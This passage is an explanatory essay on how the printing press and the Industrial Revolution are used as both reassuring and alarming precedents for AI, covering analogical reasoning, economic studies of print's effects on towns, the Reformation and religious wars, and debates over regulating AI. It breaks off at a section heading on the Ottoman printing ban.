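# Historical precedents for AI that are read as both reassuring and alarming

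## How can one historical episode support opposite lessons about AI?

People who argue about AI often look to earlier technologies for guidance. Two common choices are printing with movable type, which spread across Europe from about 1450, and the Industrial Revolution, the move to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century. Printing spread knowledge and helped make modern science possible, but it also helped set off more than a century of religious war. Industrial machinery brought an abundance that no earlier society had known, though it ruined whole trades and many workers waited decades for a share of the gains.

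Each of those claims has defenders, and sometimes one writer defends two of them at once. *Crossed Wires* (2026), a technology column in the Daily Maverick, attributes both the Scientific Revolution and "more than a century of exceptionally nasty religious wars" to the printing press in a single sentence. A reassuring reading of a past episode supports going ahead with AI or expecting a good outcome, while an alarming reading supports caution or expecting serious harm. An episode has a double reading when people use it to support both conclusions.

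Historians still dispute how much of the science and of the war the printing press caused, and economists dispute what happened to British wages. But an episode can support opposite lessons even when everyone agrees on the facts, because of how the argument works.

### The form of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out an argument from analogy in three lines: S resembles T in certain known respects; S has some further feature Q; therefore T also has Q, or some similar feature. In a historical argument, S is the source episode, the past event from which someone draws a lesson. T is the target, the case to which they apply that lesson, which here is AI and its effects.

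The printing press can support either lesson. The press made it cheap to copy text, and AI makes it cheap to produce text. A revolution in science followed the press, so one could argue that a leap in knowledge should follow AI. But the wars of religion also followed the press, and an equally well-formed argument from them concludes that AI should lead to upheaval. Neither argument gives a reason to choose one consequence of the press over the other.

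The first version is much more familiar in the technology business. Drimmer (2025), a historian of books, describes it in *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge* as a catchphrase among promoters of AI, who say that Gutenberg freed the minds of illiterate Europeans, so AI will uplift humanity too. Drimmer rejects the slogan, partly because the people who repeat it leave out ecological harm, surveillance and the labour that AI companies have taken without paying for it.

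Any such argument needs a mapping, a statement of which part of the source episode corresponds to which part of the target. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are similar. A hand press has little in common with a data centre, so an analogy between them depends on matching relations, such as the one between the cost of copying and the number of people who can reach an audience.

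The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished between an analogy's horizontal relations, which are the likenesses between source and target, and its vertical relations, which are the links within each case, such as the causal link between cheap pamphlets and religious war. An argument that AI is dangerous because the printing press led to religious war needs both. If pamphlets had little to do with the wars, then the wars are not evidence of a danger from AI, however closely AI resembles the press.

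Describing a technology's effects means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the technology or without the response to it.

### Five points where two readings can part

In a hypothetical river town, forty ferrymen each earn 100 coins a year. The town builds a bridge, and each ferryman's income drops to 40 coins a year and stays there for ten years, by which time the last of them has retired or died. During those ten years, the tolls go to the builders and nobody else in town is better off. Then the tolls fall, the market grows, and the townspeople together are 10,000 coins a year richer than before the bridge. People in a second town downstream hear about this and have to decide whether to build their own bridge.

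The verdict on an episode can depend on the time window, the years over which one counts the effects. After ten years the bridge has cost the town 24,000 coins (forty men, 60 coins each, ten years). After thirty it has brought in 176,000 on balance, with the total turning positive in the thirteenth year. The window matters in real episodes too. Britain mechanised spinning before weaving, and MIT Stone Center (2026) notes that weavers at first benefited because their yarn became cheaper. Then factory weaving machines took over, and handloom weavers' pay and working conditions deteriorated. The economist David Ricardo at first believed that machines would necessarily benefit workers, but changed his mind as he watched the weavers' living standards collapse.

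Two readers can also agree on the window but count different outcomes or different people. The 176,000 coins are a total for everyone, but the ferrymen lost more than half their income and never got it back, and the people who grew rich later were mostly others. The total also leaves out outcomes not measured in coins. The bridge may have prevented two drownings a year, and a man who had owned his boat may have ended up collecting tolls for a master. In *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, O'Connor makes this criticism of the whole debate over early industrial wages. She draws on the historian E. P. Thompson, who held that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were about health, hours, child labour, security and independence, which no cost-of-living series records.

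The third point is which cause gets the credit or the blame. Suppose the king removed a tax on the market in the tenth year, just as the tolls fell. He may then deserve some of the credit for the boom. If the council also banned ferries from landing within a mile of the bridge, it is partly to blame for the ferrymen's ruin.

Both sides of the AI debate attribute some of the Industrial Revolution's effects to causes other than machines. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a think tank that favours fast innovation, disputes that British workers waited half a century for higher wages. It adds that debt from the Napoleonic Wars and a run of bad harvests held incomes down, and that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, so there was little new output to share. Acemoglu and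 Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024) attributes some of the benefit to other conditions. It argues that automation raises wages only if it comes with new tasks that make labour more productive, or with enough extra hiring in related sectors, and that wages are unlikely to rise where workers cannot push for their share.

The lesson also depends on what the bridge is compared with. If a rival town upstream was about to build one anyway, the ferrymen would have lost their trade regardless and the town would have gained nothing, so building the bridge looks better. But compared with building the same bridge and paying every ferryman a pension of 60 coins a year, a bill that the later gains would have covered in under three years, what happened to the ferrymen looks like an injustice that the town could easily have avoided.

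The economist Tyler Cowen uses the first sort of comparison in his Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He concedes that printing brought the wars of religion and even the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and replies that anyone redoing world history "would take the printing press in a heartbeat". That seems hard to deny if the alternative is a world without printing. But it leaves open whether Europe could have had the press and fewer wars, and most people who want rules for AI think they face a choice closer to that. Cowen's partial answer is that the long period of calm Americans have known is ending with or without AI, so standing still is not an option.

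The last step is mapping the story to the new case. People in the downstream town can accept the whole story and still doubt that it applies to them. Half of the town's households might live off the ferries, or its engineers might propose a kind of bridge that nobody has built before and that could fall with the whole market on it. Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on technology policy at Oxford, raises a similar doubt in Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before*. She argues that comparisons with printing and the Industrial Revolution give a false sense of security because AI differs from them in speed and scale, among other things. Daily Maverick also stresses speed, because European institutions had decades to get used to the printing press.

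Doubts about how well the episode maps onto AI can also weaken the alarming reading. O'Connor points out that early industrial Britain lacked universal suffrage, legal trade unions and a modern welfare state, and she sees little reason to expect its wage patterns to repeat. Her argument counts as much against predicting a repeat of the bad decades for wages as against relying on a repeat of the good ones that followed.

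Cause, counterfactual and mapping are questions of fact, if hard ones. Nobody can rerun the sixteenth century without the press, and some of the facts that would settle the mapping lie in the future. The time window and the choice of outcomes and people are partly questions of value. Good records could establish what a ferryman earned in the sixth year. No record could establish how many coins in a grandchild's purse make up for one that a ferryman lost. (Some choice enters the counterfactual too. A person deciding whether to build will compare the bridge with no bridge, and a person deciding how to build will compare it with a bridge and pensions. What would have happened in either case is still a matter of fact.)

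### Who reads the past which way

Four broad camps use these episodes, and plenty of people have a foot in two of them.

The first camp expects large net gains. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) argues that history shows technology makes lives better, not worse. Cowen, also in this camp, expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, but still expects a large absolute amount of bad disruption.

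A second camp fears catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, and its members tend to dispute whether the history applies to AI rather than the history itself. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), a review of the arguments against worrying about AI, calls the inference from past patterns of innovation unfounded because the present pace has no precedent and more capable technologies are likely to bring bigger problems. To people who think this way, the fact that humanity survived earlier technologies is weak evidence about one that might kill everyone. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to Cowen's post, Scott Alexander challenges a different step. Cowen had argued that no one can foresee the results of a radical technology, and Alexander objects that "it'll be fine" does not follow from that.

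The third camp fears an unjust transition, in which AI makes society richer while particular workers bear the losses. Acemoglu and Johnson belong to this camp, as does Pope Leo XIV. The Week's *Vatican issues landmark AI Encyclical* (2026) reports that he signed his encyclical on AI on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the exploitation of industrial workers. The camp's favourite precedent is Engels' pause, the disputed period from roughly 1790 to 1840 when, on some estimates, British output per worker rose much faster than real wages (pay adjusted for the prices of what workers buy). IANS's *AI is a game-changer, but fallout for job market needs deft handling*, a report on the Indian job market, relays a warning that AI could bring another such pause.

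Those in the fourth camp expect slow and fairly ordinary change. Perez (2024), in *What Is AI’s Place in History?*, treats AI as a late development within the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in the 1970s. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) is more mixed. If AI follows the pattern of computing, it may raise productivity sooner than steam did, though perhaps by less than the most optimistic forecasts. Mounk, who is outside this camp, uses the same history differently in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, arguing that the first factories in the north of England were a sign of the upheaval to come, for anyone willing to look.

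The first camp and the third can agree on every fact. James Pethokoukis, whom ITIF calls a techno-optimist, wrote in the Washington Post that British wages stagnated while productivity rose, that mechanisation disrupted workers' livelihoods, and that later generations gained enormous prosperity. ITIF quotes the passage to dispute it, but a critic in the third camp could accept all of it.

 

Schrager, in *Permanent WFH is AI’s best promise yet*, likewise calls the first hundred years of industrialisation rough, and hopes that AI will restore some of the autonomy that factories took away. In the river town, both camps would agree on the loss of 24,000 coins and the later gain. The camp that focuses on the thirtieth year wants the second bridge built soon, while the camp that focuses on the forty men wants the pensions agreed first.

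In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue more broadly that prominent disputes about the future of AI are fundamentally about the history and future of technological change, more than about the technology itself. They ask only why people disagree about whether AI will transform society, setting aside whether it will do good or harm. "Transformationalists" think it will transform society, and "skeptics" doubt it. This division cuts across the four camps. People who hope for vast gains and people who fear extinction are mostly transformationalists, while Daron Acemoglu, who worries about an unjust transition, appears among the firmest skeptics because he declines to forecast more than ten years ahead.

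Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence without biology is possible, over what timescale one can sensibly make predictions, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. The second and third are largely questions about how to read the past. Their best example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data for Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil saw exponential growth in the historical record, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off.

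Fisher and Severini conclude that answers to their three questions cannot be proved scientifically. That seems right for the very long run, but their own account of Modis suggests that it goes too far for shorter spans. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 percent, a figure he offered as notional. Use in the United States is now about 92 percent and still rising.

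## Did printing bring knowledge or war?

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. Within fifty years printers had worked in about 200 European towns, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor of theology at Wittenberg, attacked the Church's trade in indulgences, which were remissions of punishment for sin. The Reformation that followed divided western Europe into Catholics and Protestants, who fought one another on and off until 1648.

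People who find printing a reassuring precedent emphasize the cheap books, and those who find it alarming emphasize the wars, but hardly any of them deny that printing brought both.

### Going ahead without knowing where

Tyler Cowen (2023) would keep the printing press despite the wars of religion, and he credits it with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions. He writes that nobody at the start of printing, or of fossil fuel use, had any real idea of what it would change. He argues that people can foresee the short-term effects of a radical technology, imperfectly, but are bad at foreseeing anything later, and he treats this as a reason to press on with AI.

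Instead of debating predictions that AI may well destroy humanity, Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also suspects that long argument makes people too gloomy, because it is easier to describe how a civilisation might end than how one might survive. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he supports research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

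In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He says he has trouble finding a strong version of the argument, so he tries several. Cowen may mean that things very rarely kill off humanity, so we should assume AI won't either unless we have strong evidence that it will. Alexander asks the reader to imagine an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We have no base rate for this, meaning a record of how often such things have ended badly, but nobody would conclude that the ship must be harmless.

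Alexander adds that one can always invent a base rate, but then one has to choose among several. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed everybody, which suggests that the risk from AI is near zero. But on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent human species arose from an earlier one and, by Alexander's account, wiped it out each time, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. His circle calls this exchange "reference class tennis". Comparing AI to printing just continues the exchange, unless somebody gives a reason to group AI with the press rather than with the new species.

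Cowen may instead mean that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. But listing more harmless reasons for the aliens to visit, such as science, missionary work or trade for uranium, does not make their ship any safer. Alexander estimates a 33 percent chance of extinction from AI. Cowen says only that it is "a distant possibility", which Alexander thinks is too vague to check.

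Alexander is right about the inference from uncertainty, and the history of printing helps to show why. In 1450 nobody could foresee either the religious wars or Isaac Newton. Such ignorance gives no reason to expect more good than harm. Cowen is confident about the press because he knows how it turned out, but people deciding about AI don't know how it will turn out.

However, Alexander passes over part of Cowen's essay. Cowen never says that everything will be fine. He also argues that the old calm is ending with or without AI, that waiting could mean getting a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem, and that international cooperation is not available. On this view, people have to choose between upheaval with benefits and upheaval without them. If those claims are true, they are a reason to go ahead, but they concern the present world, and the history of printing is not evidence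 for them.

### What a press did for a town

The reassuring reading depends on printing having done measurable good. Economists had trouble finding any in national figures for output per person, and some concluded that books were too small a part of the economy to affect those figures. In *Information Technology and Economic Change*, Dittmar (2011) compared towns instead, using population as a proxy for income because there are no income figures for individual towns that far back. More people died in early modern towns than were born there, so a town could grow only by attracting migrants, who came for work and wages.

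Between 1500 and 1600, towns where printers had opened shops before 1500 grew 60 percent faster than otherwise similar towns. For example, if a town without a press grew by 20 percent over the century, a similar town with one would have grown by about 32 percent.

Dittmar's explanation is mostly about commerce. Printers put out hundreds of arithmetic textbooks and merchants' manuals, which taught readers how to convert currencies, work out interest and divide profits. The first published description of double-entry bookkeeping appeared in 1494. Books were heavy, damp ruined them, and carrying them about 360 kilometres added a fifth to their price, so people in printing towns had much better access to them. One beneficiary was Thomas Platter, who wandered Europe penniless and began formal schooling at eighteen. He worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for his books, taught himself Hebrew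 and Greek, and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

Trading towns gained the most from having a press, as would be expected if merchants' skills explain the growth. The advantage was very large among seaports, although the comparison includes only sixteen ports with presses. Among inland towns, it was small enough to be due to chance.

Printers may have chosen towns that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar found that the towns with presses had grown no faster than others between 1400 and 1500, which is some evidence against this. He also used distance from Mainz as an instrument, which is a factor that affects who gets a technology but doesn't affect the result in any other way. Casting type depended on a secret mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and nobody is known to have published instructions before 1540. Most early printers had been apprentices of Gutenberg and his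 partners, or had learned from former apprentices. They spread outwards from Mainz, so nearby towns were more likely to get a press early.

To see how this helps, suppose that 50 out of 100 towns near Mainz get a press, and 20 out of 100 distant towns do. Over the next century, the near towns grow by 26 percent on average and the distant ones by 20 percent. The near group has 30 more presses and 6 points more growth. If distance affects growth only through the presses, each press must have added 20 points to its town's growth, since 30 percent of 20 is 6. Printers' choice of promising towns within each group doesn't affect this estimate, because it compares all the near towns with all the distant ones.

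With the real data, this method attributes 78 percentage points of extra growth over the century to having a press. Printing would then account for 68 percent of European town growth in the sixteenth century, against 18 percent on the simpler comparison. An increase that large warrants some suspicion. Dittmar suggests that the simpler comparison would be too low because the presence of a press is a crude measure of how much people in a town printed and read. He also allows that the larger figure would be too high for Europe as a whole if the towns near Mainz had the most to gain. As a check, he repeated the exercise with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them.

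Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts the whole technique. By 1480 presses had reached more than 120 cities in what are now twelve countries, so she sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have held a town back in 1500. She also ran simulations on an imaginary map, where an outcome depended entirely on distance from one randomly chosen place. In about 94 percent of the trials, the outcome also appeared to depend on distance from a different random place. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so distance from almost anywhere will correlate with almost anything that varies across a map.

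Most of Zhao's detailed tests concern Wittenberg, which other economists have used in the same way to study Protestantism. Dittmar's check against five other cities also partly answers her objection, because distance from those cities did not produce the same false success, though five is a small number. It seems safest to set the 78 points aside and rely on the simpler comparisons, which do not depend on Mainz. They suggest that a press helped a town, especially a port, though nobody knows very precisely how much.

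Even the smaller estimate falls well short of showing what Cowen claims. It measures people moving to commercial towns, and some of them may have come from other towns that did worse as a result. (Dittmar assumes this did not happen when he calculates printing's share of all urban growth.) It also doesn't measure discoveries in astronomy or medicine.

### From the press to the Reformation

Blaming printing for the religious wars requires showing that the press helped cause the Reformation and that the Reformation helped cause the wars. The evidence for the first link is much stronger.

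Before Luther, John Wycliffe in England and Jan Hus in Bohemia made similar complaints about corruption in the Church, and the Church largely contained them. The economist Jared Rubin points out that they lived before the press, whereas Luther's 30 publications sold more than 300,000 copies between 1517 and 1520. Printers in five cities, as far away as Basel, had published his writings by the end of 1517. Between 1518 and 1530, the movement's printers and their opponents produced about ten million copies of pamphlets.

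Printers served the Catholic Church as well as its critics. The Church was among their biggest early customers and used the press for propaganda, popular devotional works and the indulgences that Luther attacked.

Some historians of the period have been reluctant to give the press much credit for the Reformation. In their classic history of the printed book, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin refused to revive "the ridiculous thesis that the Reformation was the child of the printing press". Robert Scribner argued that the new ideas spread mostly by word of mouth, through sermons, conversation and pamphlets read aloud. This is evidence against the idea that people converted by reading alone, but weaker evidence against the importance of the press, since anyone reading a pamphlet aloud still needed a copy.

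Rubin looked for the effect in city records. He faced the same difficulty as Dittmar, because towns with many educated people or independent governments might have attracted both printers and Protestant preachers, even if neither influenced the other. He used the same instrument. The published version of *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2014) estimates that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. By that estimate, if 40 of 100 cities without presses turned Protestant, at least 69 of 100 comparable cities with presses would have.

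Drafts of the paper contain larger figures. Rubin (2011) gives 57.4 percentage points for towns in the Holy Roman Empire, the German and neighbouring states where the Reformation began, but this figure is for towns within ten miles of a press, not only those that had one. Rubin (2012) gives 52.1 points for cities with at least one press. In the 2011 draft, the difference without the instrument is 19.6 points. The direction is the same throughout, but the size of the estimate depends heavily on how one measures access to print and what one adjusts for. The published figure is therefore the one to cite, as a rough estimate.

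Rubin has also helped trace the causes back to before the press. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2021), in *A time to print, a time to reform*, study public mechanical clocks, which, like the press, were among the most complicated machines of the late Middle Ages. They suggest that towns with clocks became centres for highly skilled people, who were available when printing arrived. In the working paper, Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019) estimate that towns with clocks were 34 to 40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. The clock's influence on the Reformation was mostly indirect, and the press also had its own influence.

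The role of clocks makes it less natural to stop at the press when assigning credit or blame. If the press is partly to blame for the Reformation, so is the clock, and so presumably are the people who trained the clockmakers. Yet nobody in the AI debate cites clocks as a dangerous precedent. People start with the press because it resembles AI, not because it stands out among the causes.

Zhao's objection to measuring distance from a starting point applies to all of these city comparisons. One of her examples is an earlier finding that cities closer to Wittenberg were more likely to turn Protestant. She replaced Wittenberg with 25 other places, including an arbitrary point in the Black Forest, and got a significant result for 24 of them. By this method, nearness to Rome appeared to make a city more Protestant, with an effect more than three times as strong as that of nearness to Wittenberg.

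Her historical evidence, however, helps the case for print. She tracked 186 of Luther's pamphlets that printers issued in more than one city. Most were printed both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg and farther away, and for 83 percent of those, the near and far editions came out in the same year. A town without a press could get the same pamphlets as a town with one, perhaps a little later. If print reached nearly everyone at once, comparing towns with and without presses will miss most of its effect. A small difference between two German towns would be weak evidence of how Germany would have differed with no presses at all.

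The same speed suggests that access to ideas did not decide which places turned Protestant. By about 1525, when the first territories officially changed religion, printers in 27 cities had published at least 778 editions of Luther's pamphlets. *Adopting a New Religion (2017)*, an economic study of how the new faith spread among German territories, gives more weight to the calculations of local lords. For much of the sixteenth century nobody knew whether the emperor would tolerate Protestantism, so converting was less risky for a lord if a strong neighbour had already done so.

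Most plausibly, printing allowed a local protest to become a movement across Germany within months, and rulers then strongly influenced where it lasted.

### From the Reformation to the wars

The wars at the end of this chain killed millions of people. Estimates usually range from two to four million deaths for the French Wars of Religion (1562 to 1598), and from about 4.5 to 8 million for the Thirty Years' War, which began in Bohemia in 1618 and drew in much of Europe. Estimates of the population loss in the German lands range from roughly 15 percent to more than a third. The ranges are wide because most of the dead were victims of hunger and disease rather than battle, and because local records often don't show whether missing people died or fled.

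Dittmar comes closest to tying war to printing, when he cites war to explain why the growth advantage of towns with early presses shrank. Before any adjustments, these towns grew 20 percentage points more than other towns between 1500 and 1600, but only 7 points more between 1500 and 1800. In Germany, they grew more slowly than other towns over those three centuries. Armies emptied flourishing German cities during the Thirty Years' War. In the Netherlands, Spanish troops besieged Leiden in the 1570s, and the city, later home to a famous publishing house, lost a third of its population.

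An economist would normally treat a war as an accident that has nothing to do with the technology under study. Dittmar argues that these wars don't qualify. Catholics and Protestants fought them, and print had been critical to the spread of Protestantism, so the damage may belong on the same account as the growth. (Once he adjusts for each town's size, location and institutions, the long-run advantage no longer shrinks. It reaches about 35 percent by 1800. So the wars did not cancel the gains everywhere.)

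This is an argument about responsibility more than a measurement. Neither Dittmar nor Rubin tests whether towns or regions with more printing saw more fighting. Printing is linked to the wars only through the Reformation, which was just one of the things people were fighting about.

When King Henry II of France died in 1559, he left young sons, and rival noble families competed to control them. The Guise family led the Catholics and members of the Bourbon family led the Protestants, but both also wanted power at court. In the Thirty Years' War, Catholic France paid Lutheran Sweden to fight the Catholic emperor, then joined the war on Sweden's side in 1635. Religion alone cannot explain that alliance, but the war was not purely dynastic either. It began when Protestant nobles in Bohemia rebelled, partly because they believed the crown was taking away their religious rights.

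The Hussite wars began a generation before Gutenberg's first press. After the Church condemned Jan Hus and the authorities burned him at Constance in 1415, his followers in Bohemia took up arms and defeated several crusades between 1420 and 1431. These wars weaken the claim that only print could turn a religious protest into a lasting armed conflict. They also complicate Rubin's contrast with earlier reformers, since the Hussites were hard to suppress. But the Hussites stayed largely in one region, which fits the idea that print mattered for how far a movement spread.

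Every link in a causal chain can be real and the overall effect still fairly weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the press made something like the Reformation certain, and that without the press it had an even chance of happening. Suppose also that the chance of a great European war was 80 percent with a Reformation and 40 percent without one, because the dynasties would have quarrelled anyway. Then the chance of war was 80 percent with the press and 60 percent without it. In this example the press still raised the chance of millions of deaths by 20 percentage points, which is terrible. But most of the danger was there already, and someone who says only that printing was followed by war attributes all 80 points to the press.

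Historians cannot determine these numbers, and reasonable people will choose different ones. The evidence supports the claim that printing helped cause a religious division that people fought over, but it doesn't justify attributing the whole death toll, or any specific fraction of it, to printing.

### Witches and scientists

In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks, the historian Yuval Noah Harari also makes the alarming case, but stresses the European witch hunts. He argues that making information easier to spread does not by itself lead people to the truth, because printing can spread a dangerous fantasy as readily as a discovery. He credits science to institutions that found and corrected errors.

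The fantasy he has in mind had a handbook, the *Malleus maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), which the Dominican inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published in 1487. People had believed in witches for centuries, and a few theologians had already begun to describe them as a conspiracy in league with the devil. Kramer combined this theory with practical instructions for investigating, interrogating and convicting suspects, and he urged town magistrates to carry them out. Most books of that time appeared in a single edition, but this one went through 28. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

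Records from 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, covering 1400 to 1679, allow a test of whether the book mattered. About a quarter of these cities held at least one trial. A city's odds of holding its first trial were about 30 percent higher when printers had issued roughly three editions in the previous ten years rather than one. Trials were rare, so the absolute increase was small. A city with a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting trials in a given year would have gone to about 1.3 in a thousand.

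The example of other cities mattered at least as much. A city was more likely to begin trials if nearby cities had recently held them or if it had more trading partners. Local government also made a large difference. The odds of trials were 82 percent lower in cities of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern merchant towns, and nearly six times as high in the self-governing free and imperial cities.

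This is better evidence of harm from print than anything that connects the press directly to the wars, because it follows a particular text. It also fits what officials did. Nuremberg's city council consulted the *Malleus* in 1489 when it had to deal with accusations of witchcraft, and officials in Trier used it to justify trials in the 1580s. But the number of recent editions in any year is the same for every city, so anything else that changed across the region at the same time could produce part of the pattern. If the book caused the trials, one might expect cities near its printers to have started them sooner, and they did not, though this is not decisive because books travel. Printers may also have reissued the book because they sensed that the public was already frightened, but only five of the nine cities where they printed it held trials, so local demand does not seem to have driven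 the printing.

*Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a blog reply to Cowen, takes a view of printing's good effects similar to Harari's. It argues that the press spread ideas but did not produce them, and gives the main credit for scientific thinking to calculation with Arabic numerals, which reached Europe early in the thirteenth century. Anyone who follows the same steps of arithmetic gets the same answer, and the post argues that this prepared people to expect the same of an experiment. The post relies partly on an answer from ChatGPT, which is no authority on the origins of the Enlightenment, but the distinction between spreading an idea and having one is sound.

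Institutions that correct errors need access to what other people have claimed, and results cannot accumulate if each investigator's work is lost when he dies. In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird*, the historian Ada Palmer explains how investigators came to share their work. Leonardo da Vinci wrote his discoveries in coded mirror writing so that nobody else could use them, and the architect Filippo Brunelleschi burned his plans for the dome of Florence's cathedral. Palmer says, somewhat playfully, that Leonardo was therefore not a scientist. Around 1600, the English philosopher Francis Bacon and others proposed instead that investigators publish what they found so that everyone could test it and build on it.

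Harari is right that print did not produce science automatically, and the first century and a half of the press is good evidence for that. But print was probably one of the things science needed, because publishing to a scattered community was far easier with a press than with scribes. A hundred years after a scholar rediscovered the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote about atoms, perhaps 30,000 people could read him in printed editions, Palmer says, compared with about two dozen when the manuscript turned up. Blaming print for the *Malleus* while giving institutions all the credit for science would apply two standards of causation, since the witch hunts also needed institutions, including courts to carry out the torture that a book could only recommend.

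### Arriving in waves

Palmer thinks it is a mistake to treat printing as a single event with a date, as every verdict so far does. On her account, Gutenberg printed 300 Bibles in a small inland town, sold about seven, and went bankrupt. The bank that seized his press also failed in the business, and so did his apprentices. A printer had to pay for paper and labour in advance, and Europe had no system for distributing hundreds of copies to scattered buyers. The trade became workable in Venice, where a printer could give ten copies to each of thirty ships' captains bound for thirty cities. Palmer reckons that printers were not making money until the 1490s.

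Pamphlets followed in the 1510s, and she treats them as a separate revolution. A pamphlet could get from Wittenberg to London in seventeen days, which let opponents of the Church coordinate across Europe. Newspapers brought another upheaval later. She says print kept causing new upheavals in Europe for 150 years, as people found new uses for the same machine.

Whether the press looks good or bad depends on when one judges it. An observer in 1480 would have seen a clever trade in which many businesses went bankrupt. One in 1525 would have seen a religious movement that no one could stop, and one in 1640 would have seen a Germany ruined by war. By 1700, an observer could have weighed Newton's physics against that damage.

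It also makes AI's current place in the story harder to identify. Palmer compares the whole history of printing with the whole history of computers. She treats personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, social media and large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) as stages in the spread of one invention. On that view, a language model corresponds to something like the pamphlet, and computing's equivalent of 1450 passed decades ago. Someone who starts the comparison with ChatGPT would instead expect a slow beginning, like the forty years that printers needed to find a market. The same history gives quite different forecasts depending on the starting point, and Palmer's facts about Gutenberg don't settle which starting point is right.

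### Where the readings of printing part

The disagreement over printing is partly about what it caused. People who connect the press to the wars think it contributed to what rulers did with the Reformation, while those who stress dynastic quarrels think it contributed less. Harari and Cowen also disagree about how much cheap copying contributed to science. Better evidence could narrow these disputes, starting with a study that tests whether the places with the most pamphlets also saw the most fighting.

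The readings also differ in the period they cover. A count that stops in 1648 includes nearly all of the religious wars but only the beginning of modern science, while a count that runs to the present includes vaccines. Another difference is how they map printing onto AI, as with Palmer's waves and Harari's claim that AI, unlike a press, can make decisions by itself. The choice of outcomes explains less of the disagreement than one might expect, because Cowen includes the wars in his own list.

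The most important disagreement is over what to compare printing with. Europe with the press was surely better off than Cowen's world without printing, even at the highest estimate of deaths, but it may not have been better off than a Europe with the books and less of the killing. Dittmar's and Rubin's studies can't show whether such a Europe was possible, because both compare towns that had presses with towns that did not, rather than different ways of handling the press. European rulers did try some of those ways when they licensed printers and censored books.

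## What does the history of controlling the press say about regulating AI?

Rulers began trying to control the printing press within decades of its invention. Historians have good evidence that in 1515 Pope Leo X forbade anyone to publish a book without the Church's approval. According to a popular story, the Ottoman sultan Selim I made printing punishable by death the same year, but he may never have given that order. Opponents of strict AI rules like to cite the sultan's supposed ban, while one prominent supporter of regulation cites the pope's order.

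### The sultan and the calligraphers

At a business conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, said of the printing press that "we overregulated a technology" and that the Middle East banned it for 200 years (Hetzner, 2023, *World's first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*). In his version, calligraphers told the sultan they would lose their jobs, and religious scholars warned of fake Qurans. The sultan's advisers said nobody knew what printing would do, so he should ban it and see what happened to other societies. Al Olama compared these worries to present fears about AI, namely job losses, misinformation and the unknown. He wants governments to hold the middle ground rather than leave AI alone, and to retrain workers and offer early retirement to those too old to retrain.

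In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, says that the press "made everybody smarter" and made the Enlightenment possible, though it also brought 200 years of religious conflict. By contrast, he says, the Ottoman Empire banned printing in Arabic for 200 years. LeCun had assumed that its rulers wanted to protect religious dogma, until Al Olama told him that the ban protected calligraphers. He applies the comparison to AI by asking, "Who are we protecting by banning AI?"

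He has kept using the comparison. In a speech at a United Nations event in 2026, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he called limiting access to AI on security grounds "medieval obscurantism". That June he applied the same idea to American limits on foreigners' use of Anthropic's most advanced models, though TechCentral.ie (2026) also quotes him as saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

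LeCun points to a real neighbour that went without printing, whereas Cowen had to imagine a world without it. But the comparison bears on regulation only if the empire banned printing, the ban kept printing out, and the lack of printing held the empire back. It also assumes that AI is dangerous only in the way a heretical book is. LeCun does believe this, since he thinks people greatly overstate the risk of AI helping someone build a biological weapon. Someone who takes that risk seriously will not accept that restricting AI is like restricting books.

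### Looking for the ban

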